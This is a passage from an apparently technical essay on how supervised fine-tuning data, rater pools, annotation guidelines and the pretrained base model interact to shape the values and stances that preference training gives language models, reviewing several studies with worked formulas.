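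GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the win rates show only that models learned traditional values as GPT-4o labels them. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 86% of a test set (78% on the survival dimension). A model can win a comparison by being only slightly more traditional than the original, so a win rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of its answers are traditional.

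### Stances before and after preference training

The model that writes the candidate responses has usually been through SFT, so the SFT data partly determine what raters can choose from. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's open Qwen 3 family, on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

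The two datasets left the same network with different stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of staying neutral by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of the training steps. Alpaca left its neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Each shift matches the leaning of its dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote these, so OpenAI's choices in training that model probably reached the new models as SFT text.

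Preference training on common datasets changed models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two such datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They trained with DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. SimPO drops DPO's comparison with the reference model, and largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. They report 27 changes in stance on abortion, immigration and climate change after training on UltraFeedback, and 21 of these were 13 points or less. They describe the drift as minimal, which fits most of the figures, but support for climate action rose by 27 points under SimPO and 20 under PPO.

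Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets rarely differ in stance. They classified the stances of both responses in each pair and found that most pairs took similar stances and differed instead in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs does little to change a model's position on immigration, whatever the raters thought about it.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues selected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labels the supporting answer as preferred, and the other reverses the labels. This amounts to two unanimous rater pools with opposite views. The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance, in percentage points, for two models that had gone through SFT on WildChat.

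| Topic and preferred stance | Llama, PPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 | −4 | +56 | +7 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 | +1 | +16 | 0 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 | 0 | +85 | +28 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 | +1 | +62 | −1 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 | +3 | +37 | +20 |
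| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 | +2 | +8 | −2 |

Opposed pairs move stances, which supports the explanation, but how far depends heavily on the algorithm. DPO moved stances most. SimPO often followed the labels when they favoured support, but it never raised opposition by more than 4 points in either model on any of the 11 topics. PPO hardly moved stances in either direction.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance that SFT has already made likely and moves a model only partway towards one that SFT has made unlikely. As an example, their main text reports a change of 0.46 in support for immigration under the opposing labels. This figure is mislabelled, because the appendix shows that opposition rose by 46 points and support fell by 6. The appendix also gives only mixed support for the conclusion. For Qwen, DPO gained more with supporting labels than with opposing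 ones on 9 of the 11 topics, as the researchers' account predicts, but for Llama it did so on only 5. Llama's opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, so it must have ended at 90% or more, which is much more than a partial shift.

Gains are an imperfect test of this claim because they have a ceiling. A model that already supports climate action half of the time can gain at most 50 percentage points.

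The figures show a real interaction, whereas the one in the worked table was invented. Reversing the labels changed the probability of opposing immigration by 48 points in Llama (from a 2-point fall to a 46-point rise) and by 18 in Qwen, a difference of 30 points between base models. The order flips for the probability of supporting immigration, which changed by 59 points in Llama and 80 in Qwen. Which model responds more to its raters therefore depends on which stance is measured. The tables don't include the spread across seeds, so chance may account for part of these gaps.

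PPO's near-zero effect may also depend on the model's stance after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the effect to the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But after SFT on Alpaca, PPO with opposing labels raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. The difference may arise because PPO learns from answers the model itself samples, and a model that is almost always neutral rarely samples an opposing one. The Alpaca results need caution because the changes listed in the appendix for Llama and Qwen are identical, though their training times differ. At least one of the two tables is probably a copying error.

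### Ways round the limit

Collecting candidates from several models helps only if some of them often take the stance missing from a single model's responses. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, yet training on them did no better than training on samples from one, because the models leaned the same way. The survey covered models available by early 2025, and later ones may differ more.

Prompting for diverse responses is more effective, but 40% of sets still contained no traditional answer and 47% no survival answer. The person who writes the instruction also influences which disagreements raters see, since a request for diverse values may produce differences over religion and none over taxation. Part of what looks like the raters' influence then comes from that person.

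People can also write the candidate responses themselves, so that raters are no longer limited to what a model produced. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who could describe their own answer when none of the options suited them. The researchers used these answers to decide which value dimensions to study. Neither they nor Bhatia and colleagues trained a model on comparisons between human-written candidates, so how much these would help is an open question. In such a dataset, the writers determine how the candidates differ, so their values enter training along with the raters'.

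A developer can also repeat the cycle, training on one round of comparisons and then drawing new candidates from the improved model. Under the rule behind the worked table, base A starts at 5% and, with pool 2's leaning of +2, reaches 7% after one round. This increases its coverage, so the next round has more effect, and later rounds bring it to 11%, 21%, 48% and 84%. After five rounds, base A has reached the level base B reached after one. With pool 1's leaning of −2, base A falls to 2% and its coverage shrinks, so raters see the stance less and less often.

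Repeated rounds therefore reduce the starting model's influence without making the effects additive. The gap between the two pools on base A grows from 3 points after one round to more than 80 after five, and a study with a fixed set of candidates would miss this growth. The growth also depends on the model producing the stance at least occasionally. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the same rule needs more than a hundred rounds, and from zero the stance never appears.

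The most serious objection to the premise is that reward models score responses no rater has compared. Suppose raters consistently prefer answers that defer to official advice on subjects from travel to medicine. A reward model might extend this preference to questions about family life and score traditional answers higher, even if raters were never shown a traditional answer on that subject. The raters would then have shaped a value they never had the chance to choose. But how a reward model extends a pattern depends partly on its own pretrained network, so the raters' influence isn't independent of pretraining here either.

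Generalisation of this kind still has to work on a model that rarely takes the stance. By the log-odds formula, a reward advantage that adds 2 to the log-odds lifts a stance from 0.1% of answers to 0.7%. The GRPO runs by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a capable judge isn't enough. GPT-4o, which could recognise any traditional answer, set the reward by comparing each new answer with a candidate from the dataset. With ordinary candidates the method still failed, presumably because the two answers were usually too alike for the comparison to be informative.

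Support for climate action rose after training on UltraFeedback under both PPO and SimPO, even though most pairs in the dataset barely differ in stance. Either the models generalised from comparisons about other topics, or the few pairs that do differ in stance were enough to cause the rise. Bhatia and colleagues report no run without those few pairs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

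## Guidelines act through the raters who read them

The rule behind the worked table multiplies coverage by the raters' leaning, which depends on both the guideline and the raters. The same specific guideline reversed pool 1's preference and weakened pool 2's. In ordinary preference training, a guideline changes a label only when a rater reads it and then chooses differently, so its effect depends on what that rater would have chosen without it.

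*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which some raters ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured the ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to users in other countries. Mu and colleagues explain that when instructions are underspecified, raters may have to rely on personal biases. Here the raters relied on their own idea of a helpful answer.

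### Weighing the text against the reader

A simple model describes how raters fill such gaps:

$$L = (1-s)\,p + s\,d$$

$L$ is the rater's leaning after reading the guideline. The prior $p$ is the leaning the rater would have without it, $d$ is the leaning the guideline calls for, and $s$, between 0 and 1, is how far the guideline settles the case.

The vague guideline in the worked table has $s = 0$, so each pool's leaning equals its prior, −2 for pool 1 and +2 for pool 2. The specific guideline has $s = 0.75$ and $d = 4/3$. Pool 1's leaning is then 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 4/3 = +0.5, and pool 2's is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4/3 = +1.5.

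For pool 1 the two terms are −0.5 and +1. The guideline affects both because $s$ appears in each, so they are not separate shares for the raters and the guideline. The guideline also sets the weight of the raters' priors, and the same raters contribute −2 when it is vague.

Changing from pool 1 to pool 2 shifts the leaning by $(1-s)(p_2 - p_1)$, which is 4 under the vague guideline and 1 under the specific one. Changing from the vague guideline to the specific one shifts it by +2.5 for pool 1 and −0.5 for pool 2. For any two guidelines with clarity $s_1$ and $s_2$, the interaction is

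$$I = (s_1 - s_2)(p_2 - p_1)$$

which is −3 in the example. It is zero when the two guidelines settle the case equally well, even if they call for opposite answers. So in this model, guidelines that differ only in direction have additive effects on the leaning, and guidelines that differ in clarity don't.

Coverage then multiplies the leaning, so the interaction of −3 between raters and guidelines becomes −0.56 in log-odds for base A and −2.63 for base B. This interaction therefore also depends on the pretrained model, making it a three-way interaction.

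The model assumes that every reader finds the guideline equally clear and interprets it the same way. Experiments with human and AI raters cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Experiments with human raters

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied the definitions given to readers and measured the readers in the same experiment. In it, 354 people in the United States each rated six news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, participants saw one of six definitions at random, a short or long version of one of three concepts. Linguistic bias, for instance, could mean loaded words, grammar that hides who is responsible, or demeaning labels.

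Ratings changed with the definition of bias. The same pool of 300 articles had an average linguistic bias rating of 3.77 when the definition focused on loaded words, 3.40 when it focused on grammar and 2.97 when it focused on labels. The largest gap between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for both political bias and context bias, which is slant through omitted or added information.

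The participants' politics seemed to matter much less. After accounting for the definitions, Wessel and colleagues found that the effects of political orientation and attitudes to gender lay within ±0.10 points, the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. This is evidence against the idea that raters' priors have a large effect, at least for this task and these two traits.

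It is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants placed themselves on an eight-point political scale, so if the limit of 0.10 applies to each step, as it normally would for a regression coefficient, the most liberal and most conservative raters could still differ by up to 0.7 points. The figure is also an average over articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Conservatives may see more bias in left-leaning articles and liberals in right-leaning ones, and these effects would largely cancel out in the average.

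The experiment is also a weak test of the interaction in the formula. Wessel and colleagues matched the three definitions of each kind of bias for length, style and number of examples, so they differed in direction but probably not much in clarity. The formula predicts no interaction in that case, and the researchers found no sizeable interaction between the definitions and attitudes to gender. A proper test would need a vague and a specific guideline, each given to raters with known and opposed priors.

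Raters given the same definition and the same article often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 overall. It was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias. Two raters of the same article differed by 1.36 points on average, more than any change of definition moved the mean. But individual differences mostly average out within a pool, so swapping one pool for another with the same mix of people changes little.

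Whether pools differ may also depend on the text they judge. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for this in four datasets of harmful-language ratings. In the one with the most ratings per comment, 4,309 people rated the toxicity of 4,402 online comments. The researchers split these people at random into two halves, fitted a regression to each and kept the effects whose 90% credible interval excluded zero. Roughly 40% of these effects were interactions between a rater's traits and the wording of the comment. One suggests that women give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. How much a person cares about protecting others from harm was the only trait that had an effect of its own in both halves.

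The 40% figure applies only to that dataset. In two others, such interactions made up 2 of 7 and 3 of 15 surviving effects, and in the fourth none recurred across the subsets the researchers analysed. The figure is also a share of the number of effects, not of the variation in ratings. With over 300 text features and up to 19 rater traits, interactions must have made up most of the thousands of candidate effects, so they had more chances to survive. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, although the raters in each had similar traits and the same guidelines.

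If the pattern is real, a rater pool has many priors rather than one. Two pools might agree on most comments and disagree sharply on a few, so the effect of changing raters would depend on what the prompts are about. Maurer and colleagues could not test how guidelines change this, because each dataset used only one set of guidelines.

Raters also respond to how a task is presented. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave 917 people the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language but randomly assigned them to five screen layouts. Raters labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on the same screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language.

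Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT separately on the labels from each layout. The resulting classifiers' hate-speech predictions differed between layouts, but less than the labels had. Agreement between layouts (alpha) was 0.75 to 0.84 for the predictions and 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority labels. Training seems to have averaged out some of the raters' noise but not all of the layout's effect. A developer who rewrites the guidelines and redesigns the screen at the same time can't tell how much of a change in the labels came from the wording.

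### AI models as raters

AI raters also read guidelines, and they differ from people and from one another in how much a change of wording affects them. Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and definitions to four models. The table shows the largest gap in average rating, on the six-point scale, between any two concepts for the same kind of bias.

| Rater | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
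|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(The averages quoted earlier for human raters give 0.80 rather than 0.84 for linguistic bias. The paper contains both figures.)

Changing the definition of gender bias moves human ratings by 0.34 points and GPT-4o's by 0.96, so the effect of the text depends on who reads it. Llama's ratings move by only 0.06, but this is a floor effect, because it rates nearly every article about 1 for gender bias. Wessel and colleagues suspect that people rely on a broad, everyday idea of bias, whereas models follow the wording more literally. If so, $s$ in the formula would depend on the reader as well as the text, and even two equally specific guidelines would have different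 effects on human and AI raters.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that a guideline is working. In the formula, raters with the same prior agree perfectly even when $s = 0$. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) notes that annotators can agree while all misreading a concept, or while following ambiguous instructions in the same way. In the bias experiment, GPT-4o's ratings of individual articles correlated strongly with Claude's (0.73 to 0.82), while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who compared the two AI raters would find that they agree, and could miss that both differ from human judgement.

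AI raters don't always agree on how to apply a long guideline document either. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of models agreed 68–77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

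The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude judged it non-compliant because deliberately leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the spec's factual accuracy requirement. In another case, the response explained loan underwriting with a simplified example. o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as education. Since no judge was consistently stricter, a single number can't describe a judge's prior.

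The researchers built their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so the kappa measures agreement on hard cases. Raters would probably agree more on everyday requests, but contested political and moral questions often force the same kind of choice.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's own model judged compliance with that company's guidelines, the average scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The scores were similar when averaged over judges from all three companies, which at first seems to count against the idea that guidelines act through the raters who read them.

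Judges with similar averages can still disagree on many individual responses. In the Model Spec test, the shares of responses that o3 and Gemini flagged were one percentage point apart, yet the two models disagreed on about 23% of responses. Averages are enough for ranking companies, but preference training learns from individual judgements. The tasks also differed, since Ahmed and colleagues gave their judges one statement at a time, with examples of responses that followed it and responses that broke it, while the Model Spec judges had to find the relevant passages in the whole document. Examples and a narrower question may well raise $s$.

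### More detailed rules and better-trained raters

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that any interpretation of an instruction to be "just" will depend on culture and is likely to vary by language and era. It recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on concrete cases from diverse cultures. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes making guidelines clearer by revising ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement over their meaning. It also proposes adding instructions on how to interpret the rules, much as legal canons limit a judge's discretion.

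Both proposals are meant to raise $s$ in the formula. If every guideline had $s = 1$, the raters' priors would drop out and changing the rater pool would have no effect. Additivity would then hold trivially, because one of the three effects would be zero.

Length alone doesn't achieve this. In the bias experiment, the long definitions added explanation and two more examples, but alpha was only 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the short ones. The long definitions didn't cover borderline cases or show what falls outside the definition, so the experiment didn't test whether those kinds of detail would help.

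Narrower questions help more. Mu and colleagues split OpenAI's policy on unsafe requests into true-or-false statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgemental language, and had a language model grade each one. They report that models judge such specific points more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. But with the same statements, accuracy against the researchers' own labels rose with the size of the grader, from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 68% and 75% for the next two sizes and 94% for the largest.

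Their design also comes closer than most to separating guidelines from raters. Human raters judged only helpfulness, and the rules entered the reward as an extra term:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings, each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that a statement is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The two parts add by construction, but they aren't fully separate, because the researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank responses correctly. If the helpfulness raters had preferred different responses, the rules might have needed different weights.

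Many questions about values are harder to break down into yes-or-no statements than the style of a refusal. Under the Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe two responses about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one stressing fairness and the other the market. Both broke the rule, and the researchers point out that what counts as objective is open to interpretation. A checklist could include an item on whether a response takes sides, but the grader would still have to decide what counts as taking sides.

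Specific wording can also lead readers to an interpretation its writers didn't intend. The Model Spec says that in dangerous situations a model should try to prevent harm, but should add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked responses as non-compliant for giving CPR instructions, even though CPR might save a life, and believe the judges followed the letter of the statement but missed its spirit. In the formula, $s$ was high, but the judges took a different $d$ from the text than its writers intended. If readers differ in the $d$ they take from a text, they will differ even when $s = 1$.

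Training raters also raises $s$ without changing the text. Earlier research on annotator agreement, cited by Wessel and colleagues, suggests that training shifts the variation that depends on definitions but doesn't eliminate it. Training also complicates attribution, because it supplies guidance that the written guidelines lack. In the InstructGPT project, researchers used a shared chat room to tell raters how to handle edge cases, so giving new raters the same document would not reproduce the treatment. Selecting raters who already agree with the researchers can make labels just as consistent, but by changing $p$.

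### Putting the guidelines into the training text

Developers can also teach a model the guidelines directly, without raters. In alignment midtraining, the developer continues pretraining on documents that describe the rules or motives the model should have, usually before supervised fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in an invented world where a model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a seven-clause charter based on egalitarian principles, and others about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

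All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When Baines and colleagues tested them on cases where the motives conflict, the choices of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, depended on which documents it had read. It followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

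A small share of contrary examples undid much of this. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter about as often when asked, so measuring its values by its answers would have missed the change. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, both motives weakened. Human preference data probably contain more than 2% of judgements that conflict with the guidelines, although scattered disagreements may not have the same effect as examples that all favour the same alternative.

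The model also often failed to follow rules it had read about but not been fine-tuned on. In another run, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the remaining two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, with the same amount of reading, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

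The training method also mattered. Reading the charter gave a Gemma 4 model a 34% advantage over the control with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but only 8% with reinforcement learning. When models could reason before answering, some quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with a single seed and note that companies may have better methods. They cite an Anthropic study in which documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on new tasks, with effects that can persist through reinforcement learning, but also an OpenAI study in which the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training.

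Midtraining removes the human rater from this step, but models still have to interpret the text. An AI model usually writes the documents from a short description of the rules, so their content depends on how it interprets those rules. The pretrained network's behavior in cases the documents don't cover then depends on how it generalizes from them. Midtraining on the same charter, with the same amount of text, raised compliance with the two unpractised clauses by 34 points in GLM-4.5-Air and by 11 in Gemma 3. If that difference isn't chance, the effect of the guideline now depends on the pretrained model instead of the rater, so the effects are still not additive.

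The charter is also much clearer than most real guidelines, since its procedure picks exactly one crew for a run whenever any crew qualifies. The models therefore failed on it by not learning or applying a rule, rather than by interpreting a vague principle in different ways. The judges of the Model Spec did interpret vague principles differently, so networks midtrained on a principle such as fairness might well too, but the charter was too precise to test this.

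## What labels teach depends on the pretrained model

Even if a developer collects comparisons that cover every stance and writes guidelines that settle every case, the same labels could produce different reward models, because many reward functions fit any finite set of comparisons equally well. The comparisons determine the scores of responses like those the raters saw. How the reward model scores other responses depends on the network trained on the comparisons, and therefore on that network's pretraining.

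Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Only the random seed differed between the five runs. It set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. These models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source. On ratings of a chatbot's helpfulness, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

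When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, even at larger sizes. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the kind of response that raters compared, so it widened the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drift was weak.

Only the seed varied, so these differences came from chance. The experiment shows how much the labels leave undetermined, but not how different pretraining texts would determine the rest. The tasks were summarisation and general helpfulness, so the disagreements weren't specifically about values.

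### Two features and one set of labels

The pretrained network can determine what a reward model learns when the labels have more than one explanation. Suppose that in every pair, one response defers to tradition and uses formal language, while the other does neither, and that raters choose the first 95% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response's reward must be about 3 higher, but we can't tell from the labels whether the raters care about tradition, formality or both.

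Let the pretrained network represent tradition with strength $a$ and formality with strength $b$, meaning that one internal number rises by $a$ when a response is traditional and another rises by $b$ when it is formal. The reward model multiplies these numbers by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and here every difference is the same, so the labels impose a single condition:

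$$a\,w_1 + b\,w_2 = 3$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it. Training that starts from zero weights reaches one in particular, because each step changes the weights in proportion to $(a, b)$. This is also the solution with the smallest weights (the lowest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$), which developers often encourage with an explicit penalty:

$$w_1 = \frac{3a}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{3b}{a^2+b^2}$$

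Tradition contributes $a\,w_1$ to the reward and formality contributes $b\,w_2$, so their contributions are in the ratio $a^2 : b^2$. The strengths are squared because a stronger signal gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger value.

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, tradition accounts for 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80% of the learned reward. With the strengths reversed, it accounts for 20%. Both reward models fit the labels equally well. But when a casually worded traditional answer is compared with a formal answer that rejects tradition, the first model scores the traditional answer 1.8 points higher and predicts that 86% of raters will choose it, while the second predicts 14%.

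Labels on pairs like this last one would shrink the gap. Suppose the raters care equally about both features and so split evenly on such pairs. Let $k$ be how heavily training counts errors on these pairs relative to the penalty on large weights, so that $k$ grows with the number of such pairs. Using squared error instead of the logistic loss to keep the algebra short, and holding the original condition fixed, tradition's share in the first network is

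$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.75}{8k + 2.5}$$

The share is 80% in the first network and 20% in the second when $k = 0$, 57% and 43% when $k = 1$, and 51% and 49% when $k = 10$. Adding any number of the original pairs, in which the features always occur together, leaves the shares at 80% and 20%.

Real networks don't have two cleanly separated features, and training a reward model usually changes the internal numbers as well as the weights on them. Still, experiments show a similar pattern. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict a label equally well, a network tends to enhance the one that was easiest to decode before training, and sometimes relies on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts better. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work in which Lovering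 and colleagues predicted a feature's influence from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data supplied. These two quantities correspond to the strengths and $k$ in the calculation.

### The value or the surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine chat models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on a version of the two-feature problem. Each prompt listed a user's past choices between AI products, in which a moral value always coincided with a superficial trait. For example, the user might always have chosen a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that prioritises justice. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that prioritises justice.

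The models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Showing the models 40 past choices instead of a handful made no difference. This matches the calculation above, because more examples in which value and trait coincide add no information about which one matters.

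Some values were easier to pick up than others. The rate was 51% when the user's value was tradition, 42% when it was universalism, and lower for values such as fidelity. If reward models behaved the same way, a rater pool that chose based on tradition would pass on its value more reliably than one that chose based on fidelity, even if their labels were equally consistent.

Predicting from the surface trait isn't necessarily a mistake, because nothing in the examples rules it out, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. But explicitly telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. The models could match values to the options with high accuracy when the researchers named the values, which suggests that they had trouble inferring a value from choices.

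The benchmark is a deliberate worst case, because real preference data rarely tie a value perfectly to a trait. It also gives models examples in a prompt instead of retraining them. Developers had already post-trained all nine models, so the models' preference for surface traits may come from earlier raters as well as from pretraining text.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Christian and colleagues first studied ten leading reward models that had already been released, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 variations on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. The candidate answers came from validated word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

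Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Even so, the ten words that Llama-based models scored highest included more communion words than agency words, 3.67 compared with 2.33 on average. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and none. In an earlier analysis of the same ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words.

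This comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the reward models came from different developers, who used different data and methods. The models also differ in size, with three of the four Gemma models at 27 billion parameters and no Llama model above 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They found it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the pretrained versions and the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

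They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward, using the same inversion as DPO, and asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities gives extreme scores to junk words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by the average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a word and $q$ is Llama's. In a test on a Gemma model fine-tuned to answer with ten words about authority, the score recovered all ten. Between the ordinary Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

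The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings and data, using either about 77,000 comparisons from one collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then levelled off. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and mitigating the gap at the end of training took about 100,000 comparisons.

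If base model and preference data had additive effects, the same data would shift both models equally and the gap would stay constant. But the words that changed rank most moved in opposite directions in the two models. Gemma's reward model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's raised "families" and lowered "decision". The effect of the labels on such words changes sign with the base model, and no change of scale removes this interaction.

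A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training and, if anything, seemed to widen, and it remained after training on the largest dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, Yang's method is designed to preserve the pretrained network's ability to generate text, so some of the persistence may come from the method rather than the base model.

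Several features of the study limit how far its results extend:

- Christian and colleagues trained with fixed random seeds, so their results don't show how much the gap would vary by chance. The T5 experiments suggest that it could vary noticeably.
- The reward models they trained have only 2 to 3 billion parameters.
- Google, Meta and Alibaba had already tuned the starting models to follow instructions, so what passes for the base model's influence includes that of earlier raters and guidelines.
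- The tests concern single words, and the training curves follow one prompt. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but these are still far shorter than an answer about abortion or immigration.

They also did not train a language model against these reward models, so it is only an inference that a finished assistant would talk more about freedom or about love.

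### The same feedback on two base models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed the language models themselves. Their test comes from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices the researchers estimated how a speaker weighs three goals, with a formula that gives the probability of each reply $u$:

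$$P(u) \propto e^{\alpha\,(\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}})}$$

The three $U$ terms measure how informative the reply is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ set the trade-off among them, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker follows it.

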